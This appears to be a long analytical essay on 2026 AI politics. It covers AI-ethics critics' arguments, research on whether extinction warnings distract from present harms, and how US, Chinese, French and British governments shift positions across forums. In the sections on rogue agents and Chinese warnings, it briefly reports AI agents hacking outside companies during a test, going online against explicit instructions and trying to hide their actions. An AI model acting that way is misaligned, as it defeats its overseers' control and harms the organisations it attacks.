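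The paper also calls for restraint. It describes work on imitating human behaviour as a "bright line", where developers need to understand the effects on society well enough to prevent foreseeable harm (quoted in Willison, 2023).

Hanna and Bender listed more harms in Scientific American in 2023, including wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography, and wage theft through management software. In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches because face recognition software had matched a blurry security video to his driving licence photo. He spent about thirty hours in custody. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on such a match alone.

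### Superintelligence as a sales pitch

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month AI pause cited *Stochastic Parrots*, which annoyed the people who wrote the paper. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Mitchell added that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

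In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna argue that people who promise paradise from AI and people who warn of extinction are promoting the same nonexistent technology. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) says many on the left call such warnings "criti-hype". The scholar Lee Vinsel coined the term in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people selling it.

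AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) explains how companies benefit from claims that human-level AI is near. If it is only months away, investors have a reason to put their money in now. The technology also starts to look inevitable, since another company will build it if this one doesn't. Amodei's case for founding Anthropic starts from the same premise. AI Now calls talk of imminent human-level AI "the argument to end all arguments". A nurse who complains about faulty scheduling software will sound petty next to someone discussing the end of disease or of the human race. AI Now's *The AGI Mythology* quotes OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which advertised both the promise and the danger of human-level AI in one sentence, saying it was hard to fathom how much the technology could help or damage society.

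The critics also think such talk hides who is responsible. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* traces the harms of "so-called AI" to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Gebru made the same complaint in October 2026. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports her saying that Musk, Altman and Amodei were marketing faulty systems as superintelligent and lobbying to police themselves, to avoid liability under existing laws.

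A company can profit from a true warning, as firms that sell flood defences do, so the critics also need reasons to think that the danger is small. They usually argue that language models only recombine text. El Louadi (2025), a management professor in Tunis, tried to make a fuller case in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He examined the steps that are supposed to lead to catastrophe and found that none had happened by November 2025. Developers had not seen sustained self-improvement, and people still chose every model's objectives. He also calculated that the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose sharply.

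That last figure is weak evidence, because the best models were already close to full marks. Events weakened the rest of the case within a year. By the autumn of 2026, METR had found AI speeding up Anthropic's progress, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies during a test. People still set the objectives, and neither event shows that superintelligence would kill anyone. But "none observed" no longer adequately summarizes the record, and some models can break into a bank's computers, whether or not they understand what they are doing.

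### What the critics want from the law

Fortunately for the critics, most of their policies don't depend on what they think of the technology's limits. Their main demands are:

1. **Bans on some uses.** A framework that AI Now published with two other groups in 2023 would prohibit predictive policing and software that claims to read people's emotions.
2. **Liability.** Discrimination and fraud are illegal whether or not someone uses a computer to commit them, so courts and regulators can start with the laws they have. Karpf wants the same from the Federal Trade Commission.
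3. **Disclosure and proof.** The *Stochastic Parrots* group wants developers to reveal what they trained a model on. AI Now wants companies to show that a product is safe, instead of leaving the public to show that it is harmful.
4. **Rights over data and work.** These would cover the people who label training data for low pay, as well as those whose managers use AI. The AI Now Institute has studied apps that hire nurses as independent contractors.
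5. **Limits on data centres.** In April 2026 AI Now published a toolkit for states and towns that want to stop what it calls their "rampant" expansion.

The critics make these demands because they distrust voluntary promises. *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), from Data & Society, a research institute close to the critics, says people need "accountability-focused regulations" and no more industry self-regulation. In *Artificial Power*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) trace the problem to the size of the companies. AI Now's summary of that report names Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, and warns that nobody will hold the industry to account without confronting their power.

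The critics also want international rules to set specific duties and to have someone other than the signatory check them. Before the COP31 climate conference, AI Now's Alli Finn objected that a proposed pledge on AI had no concrete climate targets and let each signatory decide what to do. "We can't trust them to grade their own homework," Finn said. The European Union's AI Act is closer to what the critics want. It bans some uses, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) say in *The Stories We Govern By* that critical scholarship helped shape it. This kind of law is easier to negotiate than a treaty on superintelligence because a country can ban a use within its own borders without first checking what its rivals are doing. But it does little about a dangerous model built elsewhere.

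Some critics doubt that better rules are enough. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared DAIR's research philosophy with Andreessen's manifesto and a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found that DAIR gives communities the right to refuse a harmful system even when it works. They also say that some critical scholars see reform as futile. Bender seems to be moving towards refusal. In August she advertised a newsletter about leaving the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to AI (Bender, 2026). A regulator who wants to make hiring software fairer and an activist who wants employers to stop using it can campaign together for a while, but they would disagree about a version that passed a fairness test.

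### Low fear and strict rules

Gebru and Bender doubt that AI will take over, but they want it strictly regulated. On the line from doomer to accelerationist, people with such doubts should see little need to restrain AI, which would place the two beside Yann LeCun and Andreessen, who counts "tech ethics" as an enemy. Their demands would place them much closer to Bernie Sanders. Averaging the two positions would put them in AFP's cautious middle with Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose power AI Now wants to reduce.

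Strict law can be justified without the prospect of a catastrophe. Someone can demand hygiene inspections in restaurants without expecting a plague, and the case for compensating Robert Williams would be just as strong if P(doom) were zero.

Ranking people only by how much regulation they want, regardless of their beliefs, doesn't give many ethics critics a clear place on the line either. They seem moderately strict because they want rules on present harms but consider a ban on superintelligence a ban on something imaginary. Yet they also support a halt to data centre construction, mainly because of concerns such as electricity bills, water and pollution. A widespread halt would probably slow the frontier companies far more than Anthropic's six-week delay did. It would therefore do more to postpone superintelligence, which these critics think is a marketing story, than anything done by Amodei,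 who worries about it. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru said the data centres weren't really necessary.

Doubting that AI will take over can also lead people to favour lighter controls. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use them. Laboratories may invent quickly, but a hospital has to test a product, train its staff and reorganise its work. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. This delay would give people time to notice problems and keep control.

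Narayanan and Kapoor take discrimination and the concentration of power seriously, and they support transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. But they oppose nonproliferation, their term for attempts to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, such as licences or restrictions on open-weight models. They think knowledge of how to build models is too widespread for such limits to last, and that a society that relies on them will be badly prepared when a model leaks. The limits would also leave a few companies in control of powerful AI. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they would put much of the defence in email filters and browsers.

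This is close to Buterin's position and has a similar weakness. Criminals don't have to be as careful as hospitals, so slow adoption may only leave defenders exposed for longer. The ethics critics would object instead that resilience leaves the public to cope with products that companies could have made safer. AI Now would rather put that burden on the companies.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

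The critics' best-known charge is that warnings of catastrophe distract people from harms happening now. *Nature* took this view in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The paper answers that even a low probability of a big enough disaster is a good reason to look into it. Critics can reply that people have used this reasoning before. Jacobin lists earlier scares about the Y2K computer bug, nanotechnology and the Large Hadron Collider, though it concludes that a danger can be real even after false alarms.

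The mathematician Olle Häggström replies more fully in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He found that the calls to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected both sides to accuse each other of stealing attention. He admits that his sympathies lie with AI safety, which may affect what he notices. He also thinks critics such as Meredith Whittaker, who called existential risk a "ghost story", rarely explain which step of the argument for it is wrong. If the danger is real, work on it is not a distraction, even if it displaces other work.

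Häggström points out that the total amount of attention need not be fixed. Suppose newspapers print 100 stories a month about AI's dangers, 60 of them about present harms. After a famous letter about extinction they print 200, of which 90 are about present harms. The critics' share has fallen from 60 to 45 per cent, but they have 30 more stories than before. They could sincerely feel crowded out while reaching more people. A foundation with a fixed budget is different, because a grant to one field leaves less for the other.

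Häggström mentions two early attempts to measure this. Grunewald looked at signs of interest in AI ethics after the open letters of spring 2023 and found that the field gained attention and resources over the rest of the year, though this may have been because ChatGPT raised interest in AI generally. Friedrich ran an experiment and found that people who had first read about AI safety were more willing to support work on ethical problems.

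The largest study is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, using ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants saw five headlines about existential risk, five about present harms, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. They then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious the outcomes were.

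The headlines about extinction did make people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of how serious present harms would be was less clear:

| Experiment | Participants | Change in rated impact of present harms (10-point scale) | Adjusted P value |
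|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 3,000 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | 4,800 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The second experiment narrowly missed the usual threshold for a significant distraction effect, a P value below 0.05. The larger third experiment found no sign of distraction. In the first, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms by 0.18 points out of five, though this result weakened in the third. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading and more careful than their title. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

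Reading five headlines is limited exposure, however. Someone filling in a questionnaire can also rate two dangers highly without giving up anything, while a Senate committee with one free afternoon has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly says that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to regulators' agendas and research funding. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

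Policymakers' actions are mixed evidence for the charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the charge largely unsupported and uses California's governor, Gavin Newsom, as an example. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill inspired by fears of catastrophe, but signed several laws on deepfakes, so the talk evidently didn't stop him from acting on present harms. On the other hand, two and a half weeks after Amodei's September 2026 essay, Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed purely voluntary safety standards. This is roughly what Gebru says such talk leads to, though this White House might have offered the same thing anyway.

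### Rogue agents and collapsing bridges

The incidents of 2026 were awkward for people who had called the danger imaginary. According to Jacobin, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had gone online against explicit instructions and tried to hide what they had done. Some on the left did not change their minds. The British writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit", and the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asked how AI would kill everyone.

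In a *WIRED* interview quoted by Moskovitz (2026), Gebru asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" She said that when a bridge falls, people ask who built it so badly rather than hold a moral inquiry into the bridge, and that builders need permits. AI Now's Boyan Milanov similarly blamed the companies for failing to follow standard cybersecurity practice. His colleague Heidy Khlaaf separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommended the methods that risk engineers already use.

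The bridge is a good analogy for deciding who should pay. OpenAI built the agents, ran the test and failed to contain it, so "our model went rogue" shouldn't be a defence in court. The analogy is less useful for preventing the next incident because, unlike a bridge, an AI agent can look for ways round a safety barrier. Engineers who want to contain such a system will have to study how it chooses its actions, which is much of what alignment researchers do. Khlaaf's risk assessors would need those researchers' findings, even if they ignored the researchers' forecasts.

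Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long doubted the industry's claims, took a position between Gebru's and Coxon's. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, published in September, Marcus (2026) rejected the idea that humanity might be gone within five years. He thought constant talk of apocalypse had made AI's real harms worse. But he defended Coxon against personal attacks and was glad to learn what people inside the laboratories believed. His response seems more sensible than calling every warning a stunt, given what Coxon gave up by resigning.

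The critics also disagree about how to protest. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that the word "AI" has no coherent meaning, and that people who protest against it as a single powerful thing reinforce the companies' hype. The objection applies to slogans about resisting AI as much as to warnings about superintelligence. A ban on face recognition in policing avoids the problem because it applies to specific software and a specific user.

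### Campaigning beside people who fear extinction

Two political gatherings in the autumn showed how the groups overlap and how they remain apart. In September, Sanders and Steve Bannon called for stronger oversight of AI at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, and Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). In October, AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union hosted the People's AI Assembly in New York. Its speakers included the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres, and Lina Khan, who used to run the Federal Trade Commission.

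The New York speakers talked mainly about power and money, concerns that don't depend on AI escaping human control. In Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), Naomi Klein described resistance to AI as resistance to oligarchs. Her co-author Astra Taylor warned there that the debt behind the building boom could cause a crash like the one in 2008. Hanna told Hayes (2026), in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, that employers use AI as "a cudgel against the working class".

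Both groups nonetheless distrust the companies' promises, and both have opposed attempts in Washington to override state AI laws. When Amodei asked for a legal speed limit in November, safety experts complained in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that his law would still allow dangerous progress. Progressive groups have also started to make safety an electoral demand. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that one of them, Guardrails Action, threatened "active, mobilized opposition" in October to candidates who would not commit to safety regulation.

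A bill to stop the construction of data centres could win support both from people who fear AI could cause human extinction and from people who think talk of extinction is marketing. The two groups would disagree about when to lift the ban. If researchers proved that they could control superintelligence, many in the first group would let construction resume, but AI Now, which belongs to the second, would still ask who owns the data centres and who pays for the electricity.

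## Governments whose position depends on the forum

It can be hard to tell what governments want from AI policy. On 13 September 2026, during a golf tournament at his resort in Ireland, Donald Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were warning about AI disasters that would not happen. Twelve days later, the White House announced that it would hold talks with China on AI's risks and open a channel for AI incidents. Someone would put Trump with the accelerationists after hearing only the first statement, but in the cautious middle after reading only the second.

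A government's statements on AI can conflict because it changed its mind or because it told different audiences different things in the same period. Its position depends on the forum, meaning the setting in which it speaks, only in the second case.

### Telling a new policy from a new audience

Comparing statements made close together helps show whether a government's position depends on the forum, because the government has had less time to change its mind. But a lot can happen in two weeks, as it did in September 2026, so a better check is to wait until the government speaks to its first audience again. For example, a technology minister might promise founders at home that there will be no new rules, then sign a safety declaration abroad. If she repeats her promise when she next meets the founders, what she said abroad depended on the forum. If she tells them to expect rules, she has changed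 her mind.

Two statements conflict only if they address the same question, so a government can refuse to regulate start-ups and promise to warn its neighbours about accidents without contradicting itself. Absences are harder to interpret. A government may stay out of a declaration because it finds the text too strict or too weak, or because it dislikes the other signatories.

### Washington's turn towards testing

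On 11 February 2025, three weeks into his term as US vice-president, JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and he attacked European rules on American technology companies. He added that not all safety concerns should be abandoned.

By May 2026 the same administration was preparing an order to give officials an early look at frontier models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony, saying he didn't want to do anything that might "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). On 2 June he signed an order. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found its text nearly identical to a draft that had leaked the day after he refused to sign. The important difference, according to giga.law's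 *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*, is that officials get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90.

Developers take part voluntarily. The National Security Agency (NSA) will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Trump nonetheless opens the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". His staff also deny that anything has changed. Their White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists earlier steps such as a July 2025 plan to remove regulations and the scrapping of Joe Biden's AI policies.

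Vance spoke at a foreign summit and the order is a domestic document, so the two differ in forum as well as date. A fairer comparison is with an earlier order. In January 2025 Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Sixteen months later he invited developers to show their models to the NSA. He had used the same kind of document to abolish one official check on frontier models and then to set up another. He had partly changed his mind, most likely because of the models' new hacking abilities. The change was also more gradual than the contrast with Vance suggests, because the July 2025 plan already called for government scientists to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

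### What Trump told reporters, Xi and the companies

The statements of autumn 2026 are much closer together. The day after Amodei proposed a slowdown, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports his reply that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He also said "We can put guardrails", without naming any. The phrase "very negative forces" comes from the same conversation, as reported in Reuters' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), he also dismissed fears for humanity's survival as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China.

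Within a week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was working on the incident channel with Chinese officials. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes the result, which the White House released late on 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit. China published its own version the next day, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two texts describe one agreement in slightly different words:

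| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported his officials' claim that both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese officials left it out of their text. Trump's usage makes American statements easy to misread, because talks on the risks of "super intelligence" sound like they are about the doomers' main fear when they could be about anything from chatbots to drones. Neither government explained which incidents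 would be serious enough for the safety channel.

On 29 September Trump was speaking to Americans again. He and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checking that the companies promised:

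1. Controls inside the company monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking into systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

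The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him comparing it to a constitution and reports that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He also repeated his support for building data centres quickly, although many voters were angry about them and the midterm elections were five weeks away.

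When Trump returned to a domestic audience, he still opposed binding rules, as he had in Ireland, so his agreement with Xi had not marked a general change of mind. The accord is harder to reconcile with his claim that the warnings concern things that won't happen, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. In Ireland he may have been thinking of human extinction, and when he signed the accord, of hacking. He didn't specify, so the two statements may not conflict.

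### Allies in Paris and a rival in Shenzhen

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign, although both companies had signed Trump's accord six weeks earlier.

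The contents of the Call probably didn't keep the Americans away. They had already agreed with China to set up a channel for incidents, and with their own companies that outsiders should audit frontier models. The Call would have added a public promise to a group of other governments. But the administration had just been through the midterms and may have had other priorities, so this one absence doesn't support a strong conclusion.

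Ten days later Trump met Xi again, in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", though he gave no details. "Minimum guardrails", the phrase in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), would promise less than "joint guardrails". Euronews' headline that day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), sounds like a flat refusal. A new American restriction on Chinese companies' access to AI chips also took effect on the day of the meeting. Within about a day, Trump had therefore opposed global rules, supported some rules with China, and tightened the pressure on China.

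The most specific promise of the autumn is the least documented. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reported this as one of the trip's main achievements. Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. A week later, neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

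Bessent's words leave the scope of the promise unclear. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picked out and destroyed a single truck on its own would break a rule about any military decision but probably not one about major actions. By contrast, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put that commitment in writing, and it covered a single, easily identified decision.

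Whichever version Bessent meant, it seems inconsistent with the government's refusal to accept Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons. In late September, government lawyers were still successfully defending the Pentagon's action against the company. Eight weeks later, Bessent presented a limit on autonomous military AI as a diplomatic success.

### China at the UN, in Washington and in a party journal

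In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which demands that AI always remain under human control and objects to countries obstructing other countries' AI development. Chinese officials have repeated both ideas since then, using some of the same phrases, but they stress different ideas in different forums.

Chinese officials mostly offer poorer countries access to AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A year later, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Chinese ambassador Jia Guide spoke there about sharing the benefits of AI and closing the gap between countries that have it and countries that don't (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering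 over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Many UN members have no frontier laboratory and are more likely to want computers and training than a pause in AI development. China was also pushing adoption at home, where its State Council set a target in August 2025 for AI agents and devices to exceed 70 per cent penetration by 2027.

Xi talked about the dangers of AI when he met Trump. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he appealed for safeguards at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs. Xi said the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". Two days later, Vice-President Han Zheng told the UN that countries should develop AI "for the positive and for good". China's policy is unlikely to have changed in those two days, but the audience was different. Xi was addressing the only other country with comparable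 AI systems, and Han was addressing the rest of the world.

Chinese officials were less friendly towards American proposals to slow down. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded to talk of a slowdown by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Two days later Global Times, a state-run newspaper that publishes in English for foreign readers, ran *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi 2026). The Chinese experts in the article think that American companies that want to slow down and American officials who refuse to are both trying to contain China, although the two are opposing camps on the line from doomer to accelerationist. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says companies want everyone else to slow down "while they keep running". Qi gives as a motive that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models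 has shrunk to 2.7 per cent.

The claim is partly right. Amodei wants tighter chip controls on China, and House Speaker Mike Johnson cites competition with China in opposing a moratorium. But it doesn't fit Jacob Coxon, who told interviewers he hoped Chinese researchers would agree to "mutual slowing", or Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence everywhere. Ma's prediction that no company would slow down was also slightly wrong, since Anthropic later delayed its next model by six weeks. A company that wants to keep its lead can also be right about the danger.

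On 14 September, Global Times had published Chen's article, which treated the danger as real. It cites Anthropic's hacking incidents and OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities as signs that AI systems may exceed the limits their developers set, and the newspaper's headline says no winner can escape the risks. Two days later, an expert cited in Qi's article called talk of runaway AI a story that protects investors' interests. The two articles had the same publisher and much the same readers, so the forum can't explain the difference. Chen was asking whether AI was dangerous, while Qi was asking why Americans wanted to slow it down.

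The strongest Chinese warning appeared in November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) argues that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also names an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, as a possible threat to human survival. This goes well beyond what Xi told Trump, because misuse involves people doing harm with AI that obeys them, and the essay is about AI that doesn't obey anyone. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting that month was milder again, using the familiar phrase about keeping AI "always under human control".

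Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If he is right, the party's most authoritative publications had used milder language before, so the essay is evidence of a change over time. But the essay probably differs from the Shenzhen statement because the two were meant for different forums.

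The essay also weakens the common suspicion that China talks about AI safety to slow the Americans down. Party officials read about human survival, while foreigners mostly heard about cooperation and misuse. If slowing the Americans were the whole purpose, the most frightening warnings would have been in English and aimed at foreigners. One essay isn't a policy, but on 3 November China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. If those standards include tests for loss of control, the essay will look like preparation for them.

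### France and Britain since Bletchley

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and France, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". About two weeks later, Reuters reported on a joint paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for such models in the European Union's AI Act, preferring that companies follow codes of conduct. France didn't want the law to burden Mistral, a promising French start-up.

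France signed a declaration in England acknowledging a catastrophic risk from AI, and in the same month resisted binding rules on that risk in Brussels. The declaration committed France to nothing expensive, whereas the AI Act would cost French companies money. This is about as clear an example of a government's position depending on the forum as any in the American record.

France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the final statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI, with little on catastrophe. This focus reflected France's control of the agenda as host more than a change in its views, since French officials had already wanted light rules in 2023. Many people still saw it as a retreat from Bletchley.

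The Paris Call of November 2026 may reflect a real shift, since France was now gathering signatures for safety and security, but the shift is small. The AI Act, which the EU passed despite France's objections, already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Anyone selling such a model in France has stronger duties under that law than under Macron's voluntary promise. The Call let France lead on safety while giving up little, and France would have to give up more only if the signatories added deadlines or limits.

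Britain's record looks different because, in a single speech a week before Bletchley, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak took the risk of losing control of AI seriously and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He wanted government experts to study the models before Parliament wrote laws about them, so he set up an AI Safety Institute. In July 2024 a new Labour government promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the time of the Paris summit.

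Britain and the United States both refused to sign that summit's statement, but for different reasons. Vance objected to excessive regulation, while British officials complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. On a single line from doomer to accelerationist, both refusals would count as moves towards the accelerationist end. Three days later, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. That was consistent with Britain's stated reasons for refusing. Some critics suspected that ministers also wanted to please Trump, which is compatible with those reasons.

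The institute kept testing frontier models under its new name, and its work on hacking helped change minds in Washington in 2026. Britain's policy shift from safety to security lasted across forums. Whether Britain signed the Paris Call would reveal little about that shift, because a government that already tests models has almost nothing to lose by either signing or rejecting a promise of testing "where appropriate".

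### Four explanations for the contrasts

Governments might say different things because they are addressing different audiences, answering different questions, or bargaining, or because rival ministries are speaking. The pairs of statements below are close enough in date to test these explanations.

| Pair of statements or acts | Gap | Same question? | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
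| Trump dismisses warnings about AI, then agrees to discuss its risks with Xi | 12 days | Partly | Different questions |
| The US stays out of the Paris Call, then Trump backs joint guardrails with China | 10 days | Nearly | Bargaining |
| US lawyers defend the Pentagon against Anthropic, then Bessent announces limits on military AI | 8 weeks | Nearly | Bargaining |
| Xi talks to Trump about misuse, then Han talks to the UN about good uses | 2 days | No | Different audiences |
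| Global Times treats AI's dangers as real, then prints the view that they are a pretext | 2 days | No | Different questions |
| France signs the Bletchley Declaration, then opposes binding rules in Brussels | About 2 weeks | Partly | Different questions |

China largely tailors its statements on AI to its audience, stressing access to the UN, misuse to Trump, and survival to the party. Trump's statements are harder to explain this way. In Ireland, he mentioned guardrails and mocked the people asking for them in the same answer. In Shenzhen, he rejected global rules and accepted joint ones on the same day.

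The American position looks much less muddled when the questions are separated. Trump's answers in the autumn are compatible with a consistent view that companies should check their own models, that no law should slow them down, and that nuclear powers should be able to phone each other when something goes wrong. This view resembles France's position in 2023, which acknowledged the danger but left most of the remedy to companies. This explanation works less well for the military promise, because the government had told Anthropic that it would accept no restrictions of this kind.

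Rival ministries certainly played some part. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that AI reached the September summit through the trade negotiations, which helps explain why a treasury secretary was negotiating an emergency channel and later announced limits on weapons he doesn't control. Others near Trump had different priorities. Kevin Hassett, his economic adviser, had compared model testing to drug approval. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council, told AI executives that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. But Trump himself made most of the statements that seem to conflict, and disagreement between offices can't explain why one man gives different answers. Outsiders can rarely see such disagreements in China.

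Bargaining explains the cases that the other explanations don't. A government that is bargaining withholds a concession until it gets something back. Limits that the United States accepts from Anthropic would bind only the United States, while limits it agrees with Xi are supposed to bind China too. Signing the Paris Call would have brought the United States no Chinese promise in return, since China didn't sign either. The September agreement on AI was seventh of the eight items in the Chinese list, after a tariff deal and police cooperation on drugs and before two giant pandas, which looks like the result of a negotiation. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. He may have meant that both countries gain from it, as they would from an agreement on air traffic, but each still needed the other to agree.

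This explanation is hard to test because one can imagine a bargain behind almost anything. The June order counts against it, since the United States arranged to examine its own companies' models and got nothing from China in exchange. Officials wanted that information for their own defence. Bargaining therefore seems to govern what the United States promises other countries, but to matter much less for what it does at home.

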